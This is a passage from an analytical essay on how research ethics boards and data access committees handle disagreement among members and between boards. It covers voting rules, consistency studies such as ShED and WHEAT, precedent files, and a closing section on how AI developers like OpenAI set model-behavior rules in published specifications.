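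Asking this question at NIMH would have shown that members were waiting for different things. Those who worried about later drug abuse wanted data on single doses in healthy children, but researchers could hardly collect it without giving healthy children the drug. The member who thought such a dose unjustifiable without a medical reason was not waiting for data.

The chair also has to decide who will act next. After a deferral, the investigator usually has to act, so a study can lapse without anyone deciding that it should. A staff member who follows up would at least learn why. After a referral, the delay may occur within the board's own institution. The NIMH study spent about five and a half months inside NIH between the board's vote and the letter to OHRP, longer than it then took to get through both FDA committees.

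When a board postpones a decision, it helps to set a date for taking it up again. The October motion put the study first on the following week's agenda, so the postponement lasted only until then. Under the HHS procedure, OHRP has 90 days to make its recommendation, but that period starts only after an expert panel meets, so a chair who wants a quick answer also needs a deadline for sending in the papers.

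The chair also needs to know what will happen while the decision is pending. A new study can't start, so its opponents have little reason to hurry. But if one board refers a multisite study of children to HHS, hospitals where the research is already under way may go on enrolling them unless the funder or OHRP steps in. If HHS then decides not to support the research, every site has to stop, and some children will already have taken part. Suspending enrollment everywhere would avoid this, but it would also let one board halt a study that the others had approved. The chair can't make that choice for the funder, but can ask for a decision before the next child enrolls.

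## How data access committees settle split opinions

Like research boards, data access committees withhold approval by default, so nobody outside gets the data until the committee agrees. But they mainly consider a narrower question, which is whether the proposed use fits the terms under which people gave their data. Members sometimes interpret those terms differently, and even when they agree that a use fits, they may disagree about whether to allow it.

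### One request, from consent form to decision

Suppose 4,000 people on a small island gave blood for a study of heart disease. They signed a form that lets other scientists use their genomes for "health, medical or biomedical research". The data are now in an NIH archive with the names removed, and a geneticist at another university wants them for a study of alcohol dependence.

*Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* describes how NIH usually handles a geneticist's request for data. An official at the geneticist's university reviews the request first, and then a data access committee checks it against the limits attached to the dataset. If the committee approves, the geneticist must also accept NIH's data-sharing policy and sometimes a separate data use agreement.

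One member wants to approve the request because alcohol dependence is a medical condition, so the request fits the wording of the consent form. A second member objects that the islanders were thinking about heart attacks when they signed. A paper about drinking and genes could damage the reputation of everyone on the island, including people who never gave blood. Removing names from the samples doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes from naming the island.

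Cheah and Piasecki (2020) argue in *Data Access Committees* that a committee's primary role is to promote sharing, but that it should refuse a request when the risk of harm to a group is more than minimal. The two members could both accept this rule and still disagree about whether the risk to the islanders is minimal. Refusing could also hold back research that might help the islanders who are dependent on alcohol.

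If the access committee leaves the question of stigma to the geneticist's IRB, perhaps nobody will consider it. Under the Common Rule, IRBs are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study, and research on data without names may not need IRB review at all.

NIH committees can send a request back for revision, so this committee could ask the geneticist to consult the islanders or to publish without identifying the island. That might satisfy the second member, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that people who volunteered for heart research never agreed to a study of their drinking.

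### What committee members reported in 2022

Jonathan Lawson and colleagues surveyed 35 committee members around the world between March and June 2022 and published the results in 2024 as *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*. Of the 32 who said how their committee makes final decisions, 13 (41%) reported a majority vote and another 13 reported "unanimous consensus". Five (15%) said the chair decides, often after considering the members' comments or votes. One said that individual members decide.

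The phrase "unanimous consensus" doesn't distinguish unanimity from consensus. How much either differs from a majority vote depends on committee size, and about a third of these committees had only two to four members. With two members, a majority is both of them, so majority and unanimity rules are identical. With three, two members can outvote the third under a majority rule, while each member has a veto under a unanimity rule.

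A veto is a particular problem when a member has a stake in the decision. *Controlled Access under Review* (Shabani, Dyke and colleagues, 2015) reports that many committees consist mainly of the researchers who produced the data. Under a unanimity rule, one of them could block a rival's request and cite the promises made to participants as the reason. Shabani and colleagues suggest an independent steering committee or ombudsman to hear complaints, and a public log of approved and declined requests.

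Ten of the 35 respondents (29%) said that members' different readings of the data terms commonly caused delays, while 71% blamed incomplete request forms. More than a third of those who answered said their committee rarely or never consulted the original consent form, so some of these disagreements may be about a summary of that form.

The sample is too small to show how common each rule is worldwide. Even in a random sample, 13 out of 32 would be compatible with a true share from about 25% to 58%. The respondents were volunteers, and some came from a working group on access standards that three of the survey's four authors led, so they probably care more about procedure than most members do. The survey also counted people rather than committees, so two colleagues could have described the same committee. It does show that committees have no standard rule for split opinions, but not how often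 opinions split.

### PIONEER requires 80% support to release data

Gallier, Price and colleagues (2021) set out detailed voting rules for PIONEER, a British acute-care data hub, in *Infrastructure and operating processes of PIONEER, the HDR-UK Data Hub*. PIONEER holds the records of patients who did not specifically consent to this use but can opt out. Its Data Trust Committee consists of members of the public. Before the committee discusses a request, staff check the applicant for problems such as past data breaches or links to the arms or tobacco industries, and rate the request's risk green, amber or red.

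The committee tries to reach a unanimous decision through discussion. Experts may advise the members but have no vote. If the members can't all agree, releasing the data requires 80% support. On a committee of ten with everyone present, three opponents can therefore stop a release that the other seven support, and the hub must accept the refusal. If eight members support the release, the hub can still refuse it or remove some of the data.

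A high approval threshold makes sense when people never gave specific consent for the use of their data, because almost everyone on a panel of fellow citizens then has to find that use acceptable. A mistaken release can also be hard to undo. In April 2026, de-identified data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, reportedly appeared for sale or exchange on commercial platforms overseas.

In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) use the case to argue that oversight must continue after a committee grants access.

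PIONEER normally keeps the data in a secure online workspace and lets only aggregate results leave. This makes misuse less likely and weakens the argument for an 80% rule, because the hub can cut off a researcher who breaks the terms. The high threshold hurts patients whom a blocked study would have helped.

The rule is also unclear about absent members. Half the committee is a quorum, so a ten-person committee can meet with five members. The protocol requires the support of "80% of the DTC" (Data Trust Committee). If that means 80% of all ten members, a release needs eight votes, so a meeting of five cannot approve one. If it means 80% of those present, four votes are enough.

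The protocol is a plan, so it doesn't record how often the committee splits. Iqbal, Moniz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the implementation of a data trust committee*, interviewed 13 people involved with a similar committee at a London hospital, where patients and staff decide by consensus. Many members were unsure of their role at first. Some compared their work to a research ethics committee's, while others emphasized making applications faster and clearer. A voting rule won't reveal whether members are answering different questions, as they may be when one opposes a request because it offers patients little and another supports it because the data are secure.

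### DIRECT sends hard cases upward

DIRECT was a European diabetes project that pooled data from universities and drug companies. *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* (Teare, de Masi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed to give the project's partners quick access to the data.

Three people saw every request first. Any two of them could approve it if it was straightforward, send it to the full committee, or refer it to whoever had supplied the data. The full committee had seven members, who led different parts of the research, and five of them had to respond by a deadline. If they couldn't decide, or the researcher disagreed with them, the case went to the project's Management Board. The funders gave a final opinion if the dispute continued.

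By the time of the paper, the project had received more than 60 requests and approved almost all of them. Researchers needed an approved analysis plan before they could apply, so they had probably dealt with many objections already. All the requests were also within the project's scope, so none tested how the system would handle a more controversial use.

The deadlines kept members who were slow to reply from delaying researchers, and having three members review requests first saved the rest of the committee time. But if two of the three wanted to approve a request, the third could not force a wider discussion, even if that person was the group's only ethics specialist. Letting any one of them refer a request to the full committee would have fixed this, but would have given the committee more work.

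The higher levels consisted of people who ran or funded the research, so they had reasons to want it to go ahead. Researchers could appeal a refusal to them, but the procedure had no way to appeal an approval. PIONEER has the opposite bias, because only refusals by its committee are final.

### GENIE gives European members extra votes

Project GENIE pools genetic data from tumors at cancer centers in several countries. Its steering committee decides how the project runs and whether other platforms may redistribute the data, but it doesn't vote on individual access requests. Micheel, Sweeney and colleagues (2018) report in *American Association for Cancer Research Project Genomics Evidence Neoplasia Information Exchange* that each European member has 2.5 votes, to balance the regions, and that the rules allow one appeal against any decision.

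Of the eight founding institutions, five were American, two European and one Canadian. With one vote per institution, the Europeans would have had two votes to the Americans' five, but the extra weight gave them five as well. The committee also includes four representatives of the American Association for Cancer Research, which runs the project, so the American side could still have more votes.

This weighting protects European centers from losing every transatlantic dispute, which matters because they work under different privacy laws. But it uses region as a stand-in for opinion, so if the French and Dutch centers disagree, their extra votes cancel out. The weights also need revising as the membership changes, because a third European center would bring Europe's total to 7.5.

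Other networks have considered weighting votes differently. One person interviewed for *Anonymization, accountability, and access* asked whether institutions with larger datasets should have more say. That would reward the institutions that contribute the most data, but patients at a small hospital have just as much at stake in how researchers use their records.

GENIE avoids voting on each ordinary access request by setting a timetable in advance. Each institution has sole use of its new data for six months, the consortium has access for another six, and then the data are released to the public. Users of the public data must accept terms meant to protect patients' privacy. The steering committee had granted all five redistribution requests it had received, so there was little evidence of how the weighted votes or the appeal would work in a serious dispute over access.

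| | PIONEER | DIRECT | GENIE steering committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members of the public | Three people, then seven research leaders | Member institutions and association representatives |
| If members disagree | Release needs 80% support | Case can move to a higher level | European members have 2.5 votes each |
| After the decision | Refusal binds the hub | Researcher can take a refusal higher | One appeal |
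| Main cost | A few members can block useful research | Two people can approve a request alone | Region stands in for opinion |

### Turning consent terms into code

Software can settle some disagreements about what a consent form allows. The Data Use Ontology is a standard vocabulary of permitted uses, such as "general research use" and "health, medical or biomedical research". Each dataset has labels from this vocabulary, and researchers label their requests with the same terms. The Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), which the Broad Institute in Massachusetts developed, compares the two sets of labels.

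Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, explain how DUOS matches data requests to datasets. Health research is a subcategory of general research, so a request for health research matches a dataset open to general research, but a request for general research would not match a dataset restricted to health research. DUOS can combine several terms, and it currently suggests a decision to the committee rather than deciding by itself.

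In a comparison of 51 requests, DUOS made the same decision as the human committee on all 51. This is a good result, but the test was small enough that a system that disagreed with people on 5% of requests would still have about a 7% chance of matching them on all 51. Australian BioCommons, which supports research data infrastructure, gives a more cautious figure of over 90% agreement in testing. Agreement also doesn't prove that a decision was right. If the committee and the software both misread a consent form in the same way, the comparison would count that as a success.

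DUOS would probably approve the alcohol study, since a study of a medical condition matches data open to health research. Its decision would match the first member's opinion every time, unless someone had added a restriction to the dataset. DUOS determines whether the use fits the label, which the two members never disagreed about.

Some disputes about wording are settled earlier, when the dataset is labeled. If a consent form allows research on "diabetes and related conditions", whoever labels the dataset has to decide whether obesity counts. Every later applicant then gets the same answer, which is fairer than having it depend on who attends the meeting, but a wrong answer also affects all of them.

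Label matching also depends on honest applicants. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study follows thousands of American children, and NIH controls access to its data. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, The New York Times, 2026) reported that fringe researchers had got past NIH's safeguards and used children's data in at least 16 papers. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* told families that one person had given misleading information to get access. Software that compares labels cannot question an applicant's stated purpose. A human committee can, although it may still miss a false one.

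Common legal conditions can make data access decisions more consistent without software. In *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions*, van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues (2026) propose machine-readable rules for Dutch data because institutions there interpret the same law differently, and some demand written consent even where the law doesn't require it. They also describe how Finland, whose permits don't use a formal machine-readable language, created a single permit authority with common legal conditions. This cut waits for data from several sources, which had been as long as 14 months, to a few months on average.

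Committee members are more willing to automate some decisions than others. In Lawson's survey, 29% were interested in letting a system approve or reject requests for general research without human review, but only 11% were interested in doing so for ancestry research. Another 46% were interested but unsure of the technicalities, and 23% were not interested.

Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues interviewed 17 committee members for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (2024), and all of them rejected full automation. They were happy for software to find missing documents or check an applicant's identity, but they wanted people to judge privacy, harm to groups and the purpose of a study. One said that some requests need "a little bit of mulling over". Many worked at large, well-funded institutions, so committees with fewer staff might be more willing to hand over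 decisions.

### The dispute over Foresight

In 2025, people outside the approval process in England contested a decision to give researchers access to patient records for Foresight, an AI model trained to predict health outcomes. According to the British Heart Foundation, whose data science center helped the researchers get access, the Foresight pilot went through "rigorous approval processes". The pilot used de-identified data from the 57 million people living in England, inside a secure NHS system.

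Some of these data came from general practitioners (GPs), who had supplied them for Covid-19 research. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the doctors' professional bodies said they hadn't known about this use. In a June statement, the Royal College of GPs (2025) said it wanted to be sure the data weren't being used beyond their intended scope. A joint committee of GPs called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator, and NHS England paused the project.

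The dispute is partly about what counts as Covid research. The British Heart Foundation says that covering the whole population lets the model make predictions for all demographic groups and for rare conditions, which sounds much broader than Covid research. A machine-readable label could have made the restriction harder to overlook, but someone would still have had to decide whether training this model qualified.

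The doctors also objected to how they had learned of the decision. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and many patients would expect their own doctor to know about a project like this. Even a unanimous vote by the approving bodies would not have resolved that complaint. NHS England was able to stop the work because the model and the records had stayed inside its system.

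## How often different boards decide the same case differently

The doctors who objected to Foresight had not sat on the bodies that approved it, so their dispute is weak evidence of how two similar committees would have judged the same request. To find that out, researchers have to give several committees the same case and compare both their decisions and their reasons. The reasons matter because if two boards refuse a study on unrelated grounds, an investigator who resolves one board's objections will still be refused by the other.

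Researchers can give boards a protocol with known faults and see which boards find them, though the boards usually know it is an exercise. They can also follow a real study through the boards at every participating hospital. This is more realistic, but investigators rarely submit a study they expect boards to refuse, so most of the decisions will be approvals or conditional approvals.

### Flawed protocols and real studies

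In a test published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three faulty protocols to 32 IRBs at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 agreed to review them. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies, the boards' judgments varied, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same defects. An investigator who corrected every defect one board listed could therefore have missed one that another board found.

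The chair of one participating board objected that judging scientific design wasn't an IRB's job. If other members thought the same, some of the boards that passed a bad design may have noticed the flaws but considered them outside their responsibility. The Common Rule gives boards at least some responsibility for judging design, since they must find that the risks are as low as sound design allows.

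Boards agree much more often on whether to approve real studies. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015) describe submitting one study of children and another of stroke patients to a total of 35 boards, all but one in Germany. No board objected to either study, but the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days, and 15 boards wanted changes to the consent documents. About a third of those changes concerned grammar and readability.

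These boards did not judge the studies independently. The board at each study's coordinating site reviewed it first, requesting 19 changes to one study and 15 to the other. Later boards received that board's approval along with the study documents, and none requested more than ten changes. The first board's review may have fixed most of the problems, or the later boards may have been less strict because another board had already approved the study. Four of the later boards accepted an earlier decision without doing their own review.

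*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes an even easier case. Nurses at 14 US hospitals were to note on a pocket card whenever something in their routine work went wrong. A university board in San Antonio had approved the study with verbal consent, and each hospital received ready-made application forms based on that approval. All 14 hospitals got approval without revisions. Thirteen of them had their own boards review the study, and 12 of those boards required the nurses to sign a consent form, while one accepted verbal consent as the San Antonio board had.

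Boards can also agree on whether to approve a study but disagree about how risky it is. Kästner and colleagues cite a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 US boards. Seven considered it minimal risk and approved it through a faster review, while 24 sent it to a full meeting. The faster reviews took 32 days on average, and the full reviews took 82.

High agreement on ordinary studies is weak evidence that boards are consistent. The hospital board that Chlebowski studied in the 1980s approved about 92% of new protocols. If two boards each approved 92% of studies at random, they would still agree about 85% of the time. To learn much about consistency, researchers need cases that some boards might refuse.

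### Three exercises in England

In an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate (ShED), the Health Research Authority sends a real application that has already had a final decision to around twenty of its committees (it had 67 at the time). Each committee reviews the study at a normal meeting and sends in its minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analyzed two of these exercises and a third that researchers had run without telling the committees.

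Fifteen committees reviewed ShED 19, a placebo-controlled trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted answers or changes first, and six gave an unfavourable one. Fourteen had questions about the trial's aims and outcomes, ten were concerned about side effects or worsening infections, and five wanted evidence that the medicines regulator had approved the herbs. Committees also interpreted the word "storage" in the law on human tissue differently. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees gave an unfavourable opinion when others with similar concerns gave a provisional one.

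Twenty committees in ShED 20 reviewed the same study, which tested whether a "safer sleep box" was practical for newborns who share a bed with a parent. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. The five rejected the study because they thought the box might be unsafe or because the study would recruit vulnerable young mothers. Other committees saw these mothers as a necessary part of the research. More information about the box might have settled the safety objection, but the committees disagreed about recruiting the mothers even though they had the same information about who the mothers were.

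In both exercises, the committees knew their decisions would have no effect, and they could not question the researchers. Some seem to have made too many comments because it was an exercise, while others made surprisingly few.

The third exercise avoided these problems. Researchers took WHEAT, a planned trial comparing two common ways of managing premature babies around blood transfusions, to 12 committees that did not know they were being compared. They attended six of the meetings and offered to speak to the other six committees by phone. They were willing to change the trial, except for four features they wanted to defend. One was opt-out consent, in which a baby joins the trial unless the parents say no.

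One committee approved the WHEAT trial immediately, one refused it, and ten asked for a written response. After reading the responses, eight of the ten approved it and two refused, so in total nine committees approved it and three refused.

The correspondence resolved most of the objections. Nine committees disliked a statement in the parents' leaflet about the benefits of taking part in research, and eight of them accepted a different wording. One committee questioned the short information sheet but later accepted it. But all three committees that refused the trial considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, an objection the researchers could not answer with more information about the babies. Two of the three thought opt-out consent inappropriate for any randomized trial.

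### The chance that two committees agree

A simple measure for comparing the exercises is how often two committees picked at random would have reached the same verdict. The 15 committees in ShED 19 form 105 possible pairs. The nine that gave provisional opinions form 36 pairs that agree, and the six that refused form another 15, so 51 of the 105 pairs agree, or 49%. The same calculation gives 61% for ShED 20 and 59% for WHEAT.

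| | ShED 19 (herbal medicine) | ShED 20 (sleep boxes) | WHEAT (premature babies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Verdicts | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable |
| Chance that two committees agree | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Average consistency score | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

These figures are low. Even if the ShED 19 committees had split as evenly as possible, 8 to 7, two committees picked at random would have agreed 47% of the time.

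The ShED figures might have been higher if the committees had been able to talk to the researchers, as they can in a normal review. Trace and Kolstoe think the final decisions would probably have been different. But WHEAT suggests that talking to researchers doesn't always make committees agree more. Before the researchers replied, 10 of the 12 committees had given the same answer, "not yet", and two picked at random would have agreed 68% of the time. That rate fell to 59% once the committees had to choose between yes and no. A provisional opinion can hide disagreement between committees, just as a deferral can hide disagreement between members.

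These results don't show that English committees disagree about 40% of the studies they see. The herbal trial was unusually contentious, and the WHEAT researchers expected to have to defend opt-out consent. With only 12 committees, a single refusal also changes the result a lot. If the WHEAT committees had split 10 to 2, the rate of agreement between pairs of committees would have been 70%.

The exercises also gave each committee the case only once. If a committee might have decided differently a month later, with other members present, some of the apparent variation between committees is variation within them. Separating the two would mean giving a committee the same case again after it had forgotten its first review, which would be hard to arrange.

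### What the consistency score measures

Trace and Kolstoe were more interested in the committees' reasons than in their decisions. They sorted the comments in each set of minutes into themes, such as data protection or the use of vouchers as payment. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees raised it, though they also included a few raised by exactly half. A committee's score is the share of its themes that were top themes. Scores can range from 0, for a committee that raised no top themes, to 1, for a committee that raised only top themes.

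The averages were 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32. The herbal trial's average of 0.23 means that about three-quarters of the points a typical committee made were ones most other committees did not make. Only one committee in any of the exercises scored above 0.5. It reviewed WHEAT, and six of the ten themes it raised were top themes.

Much of this variation is harmless. The committees raised 130 themes about the herbal trial, and 37 of these were about clarifying or updating the participants' information sheet. Some differences may arise because one committee has a member who cares about punctuation. Such points still take up researchers' time, as well as some of the 45 minutes or so that a committee typically has for each study.

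The score is seriously flawed as a measure of quality, though, because it falls when a committee notices something the others missed. Suppose a committee raises ten themes about the herbal trial, four of them widely shared, and scores 0.40. Then a pharmacist on the committee realizes that one of the herbs interacts dangerously with a common blood thinner, which no other committee has spotted. Now four of the committee's 11 themes are widely shared, and its score drops to 0.36.

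The real results show the same effect. In ShED 19, one committee raised seven of the eight top themes, nearly everything the committees collectively thought important, but scored 0.19 because it also made 30 other points. Another raised only four of the eight but made just five other points, so it scored 0.44, the best result in the exercise. A committee could get a perfect score by asking only about the trial's aims.

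The score can also count disagreement as agreement, because Trace and Kolstoe recorded which subjects committees discussed, not whether they approved. All 12 WHEAT committees discussed opt-out consent, so it counts as the most widely shared theme even though it was the issue that divided them.

Trace and Kolstoe suggest that a committee whose score is far from the rest might need training or mentoring, though it would be wise to read its comments first. Exercises could also borrow from Goldman and Katz by using protocols with known faults, agreed on beforehand by people who won't be reviewing them. Organizers could then count separately the faults each committee missed and the unnecessary demands it made. This would work for a drug interaction, but not for opt-out consent, where there is no agreed answer to compare with.

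### Ethics consultants and identical cases

There is less evidence on hospital ethics consultants. Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, gave the same case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease to a physician and an ethicist from the US and a physician and an ethicist from Japan. All four wanted to help the people involved reach a consensus, but their assessments and recommendations differed. Four people are too few to compare the two countries.

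*On what grounds?*, a pilot study by Turner, Brummett and Salter (2025), found that clinical ethicists rely on largely different references when they deal with the same topics. The study leaves to future research whether this leads them to different recommendations. Two consultants could cite different articles and still reach the same conclusion.

*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* reports how twelve individual practicing physicians answered a larger set of medical ethics questions, written by language models. The physicians rated the questions as only moderately complex but agreed with one another just 55.9% of the time. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time and with the physicians 57.9% of the time. The models' greater consistency doesn't make their answers better, since models trained on similar text may well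 share the same mistakes.

These people answered alone, and deciding as a committee might have reduced some of their differences. How much depends on how many members really take part in the decision.

### Why boards differ

Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 US institutions. Many made the usual defense of local boards, that they reflect the values of their communities, but none gave a clear example of two communities whose values differed.

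The best attempt came from a chair in a rural area, who said that local patients were more reluctant than city people to join invasive studies. The chair explained that people there knew less about research and that some would have to drive three hours to take part. Another chair argued strongly that only a local board can judge the risks to local patients, but also mentioned working in a consortium of institutions and seeing little difference between their boards apart from wording.

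Local boards knew useful facts. One board reviewed a study of parenting skills meant to help young mothers living without family support. Its members knew that the chosen hospital accepted only private patients, so the poor mothers who could benefit most would never hear about the study. A board in another state could easily have missed this, but it could have asked, and it would probably have objected too once it knew.

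Interviewees attributed the differences between boards to personality and history. Some boards were "nitpicky" and others "user-friendly", depending largely on the chair and the most vocal members. Some had become cautious after federal audits, or after the government shut down research at their institution, and stayed cautious afterward. Boards could also hold grudges. After a vice-dean at one institution tried to use his position to get a study approved, the board examined his later submissions more closely.

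Vague rules allow boards to decide the same case differently. One chair said that boards have "absolutely no guidance" on what counts as a slight increase over minimal risk for children, the question that divided NIMH's board over the stimulant study. Pride may also contribute. An administrator said that a board won't simply adopt another's conclusion because "we don't like other people telling us how to run our own shop".

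Klitzman's interviewees were mostly chairs and administrators, and only one was a community member, so they may not have been the best people to ask about community values. But their failure to identify any is more telling because they wanted to keep local review and so had a strong reason to find them.

Boards probably disagree with each other more often when their members defer to one another, because a large board averages out its members' individual leanings only if most of them form their own opinions. Suppose each person qualified to sit on a board has a 70% chance of supporting a certain study. If 15 members judged it independently and the majority decided, the board would approve it about 95% of the time, and two such boards would agree in about 90% of cases. If only three members decided and the rest followed, agreement would drop to 66%. If everyone followed one person, it would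 drop to 58%.

### Whether boards should agree

The first argument for consistency is fairness. A study in England normally goes to one committee, and WHEAT went to 12 only because its researchers wanted to compare them. A team submitting the same protocol in the normal way would have had roughly a one in four chance of refusal, depending on which committee reviewed it. Inconsistency can also be unfair to patients. If one hospital's board requires an extra safety test and another's doesn't, people in the same trial get different protection for reasons unrelated to them.

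Inconsistency also raises costs and delays research. Enzle reports complaints from drug companies and investigators in Canada that different boards demanded opposite changes to the same protocol, even though a trial needs to use the same methods at every site. In one US multisite study described by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, the researchers spent more than $100,000 in staff time, mainly because local boards wanted their own standard wording in the consent forms. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found cases in which IRB processes delayed important research by more than a year without any real ethical concern, which also delayed results that might have benefited patients.

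*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) argues that boards have to choose between consistency and considering every morally relevant detail. Boards could guarantee consistency by applying a fixed procedure, but any such procedure leaves out some of those details. If boards use discretion instead, they can consider these details but may weigh them differently from one another. The article compares this to the choice judges face in criminal sentencing and favors discretion, with some safeguards.

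The comparison with judges is a good one, but it justifies less variation than boards actually show. Judges need discretion because two thefts are never quite alike. One thief may have been hungry and another greedy, and a fixed sentence would ignore the difference. The 12 WHEAT committees, however, all reviewed the same trial. The need for discretion explains why a committee should be free to treat WHEAT differently from another trial with opt-out consent, but not why WHEAT itself should be approved in one city and rejected in the next. Anyone defending that would have to argue that both answers were reasonable and that no higher body was better placed to choose.

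Reasonable people disagree about opt-out consent, and a single national answer would impose one side's view on everyone. But the current system also imposes one side's view on researchers, and which view they get depends on the committee that reviews their study.

Enzle has a different argument for letting several boards review the same study: the minority board is sometimes right, just as a lone objector within a board can be. Nine boards may overlook a subtle danger that the tenth spots.

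If each board has a 20% chance of finding a certain fault, and ten boards work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. That's a strong argument for more than one review, but more reviews also bring more unnecessary demands. If each board has a 5% chance of insisting on some pointless change, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 40%. Separate boards also don't meet. A member who spots a danger has to convince the colleagues in the room, whereas a board can refuse a study without ever explaining why to the boards that approved it. On average only two of the ten boards would find the fault, and unless somebody told the other eight, the study would go ahead unchanged at their hospitals.

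The benefit Enzle describes therefore depends on boards sharing their objections. A simple rule could require sponsors to send any refusal, with its reasons, to all the other boards reviewing the study. Those boards could then reconsider the study. Where a single board decides for every site, the second opinion has to come from someone else, such as a reviewer whose only task is to look for what the board missed.

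Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* finds no justification, however, for differences that come from misunderstanding the regulations. Nobody benefits when a committee decides a case differently because it has misread the law on storing human tissue.

Consistency is appealing partly because it can be counted. According to HHS's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, there are no validated measures of how well boards protect the people in studies, so an administrator may end up measuring agreement instead. But boards can agree with each other and still fail to protect people, for example if they all overlook the same danger.

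### Shared exercises, templates and files of past decisions

The best remedy depends on why the boards differ. When they interpret a rule differently, as with "storage", the regulator can clarify the rule. A central ruling could also settle some disagreements about values. For example, two of the committees that refused WHEAT objected to opt-out consent in any randomized trial, not just this one. A national body could hear both sides and issue one answer for all committees. The answer might be wrong, but it would be public, and critics could challenge a single decision.

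Shared exercises like ShED are good at finding such disagreements. The Health Research Authority sends the results to the committees that took part and uses them to plan guidance and training. Trace and Kolstoe offer their score as a benchmark for testing whether such efforts work, but did not test any. The exercises would be more useful if committees could question the researchers, and if somebody observed the meetings, since minutes don't show how a discussion developed or who led it. It might also help to have members of two committees that reached opposite verdicts explain their reasoning to each other.

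English committees have a standard form for minutes, with the same ten headings as their review form. The form has made minutes look more alike, but committees often wrote that no issues had arisen under a heading and then gave an issue of that kind as a reason for their decision. Some of the staff who take minutes dislike the form and would rather record the discussion as it unfolds. A template can remind members to consider risk, but they still have to judge how much risk is acceptable.

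Templates for applicants may speed up approval. The hospitals in the nurses' study got approval in an average of 14 working days, which Patel and colleagues attribute partly to the ready-made forms. But the study had no comparison group, and it carried so little risk that boards might have approved it quickly anyway. Even with the forms, 12 boards asked for signed consent where the first had accepted spoken consent.

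Some people want ethics boards to deal with inconsistency as courts do, by following earlier cases. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* (Bean, Henry and colleagues, 2010) describes a "decision bank" at Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, which files the ethics board's past decisions by issue, such as consent, study design or privacy. The bank was still at an early stage then. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who worked on a later attempt in the US, says in Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions* that formal ways of looking back at earlier decisions are rare. Most boards rely on what their members and staff remember.

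The American project began with studies that compare existing treatments. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, tried to design a summary of each decision that would be complete, accurate, easy to search and quick to produce. This was harder than they expected because these aims conflict. Including every detail a future board might need takes a long time, so a summary written in five minutes will probably leave out the detail that made the case difficult.

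Poor records are also a problem. To judge whether an old case resembles a new one, members need to know why the board decided as it did. The minutes of English committees often didn't make clear why one committee refused a study and another with similar concerns did not, so filing them would preserve the decisions but often not the reasons for them.

Keeping a private file of past decisions can also make each board more consistent with itself without bringing it closer to other boards. Suppose two hospitals each start a decision bank, and one allows opt-out consent in its first case on the question while the other refuses it. If both follow their own precedents, the disagreement will outlast the members who caused it. Ohio State University avoids this among its own boards by having a committee take up their inconsistent decisions. To avoid it between institutions, boards would have to share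 their files, with confidential study details removed.

A board should be free to depart from an earlier decision as long as it explains why. A board that noticed a new danger could then act on it, and the next board could read the explanation. Researchers could also find out before they apply what a board is likely to object to, which they can rarely do now.

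## How AI developers decide disputed questions of model behavior

Researchers can rarely find out in advance what an ethics board will object to. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can find out more, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how their models should behave. But neither company reveals much about how it settles staff disagreements about what those documents should contain.

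Deciding how a model should behave is different from deciding whether to train or release it. For example, whether a chatbot should write an erotic story for an adult who asks is a question about behavior. Developers usually handle questions about capabilities, such as whether a new model is too good at hacking to release, under a separate policy with different people in charge. The two kinds of decision overlap when a company holds back a model because it behaves badly.

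### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's rules for model behavior are in its Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some are hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, such as refusing to help make a bomb. Others are defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something different. For example, the model will usually insult a user who asks it to for fun.

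Defaults make some disagreements less important. If half the staff find a model's tone too blunt and the other half like it, the company can pick one tone and let users change it. Hospital ethics consultants do something similar when they tell a family that several options are acceptable. But somebody still has to choose the default, and many users will never change it. Users can't change a hard rule, so the staff have to agree on a single answer or overrule someone.

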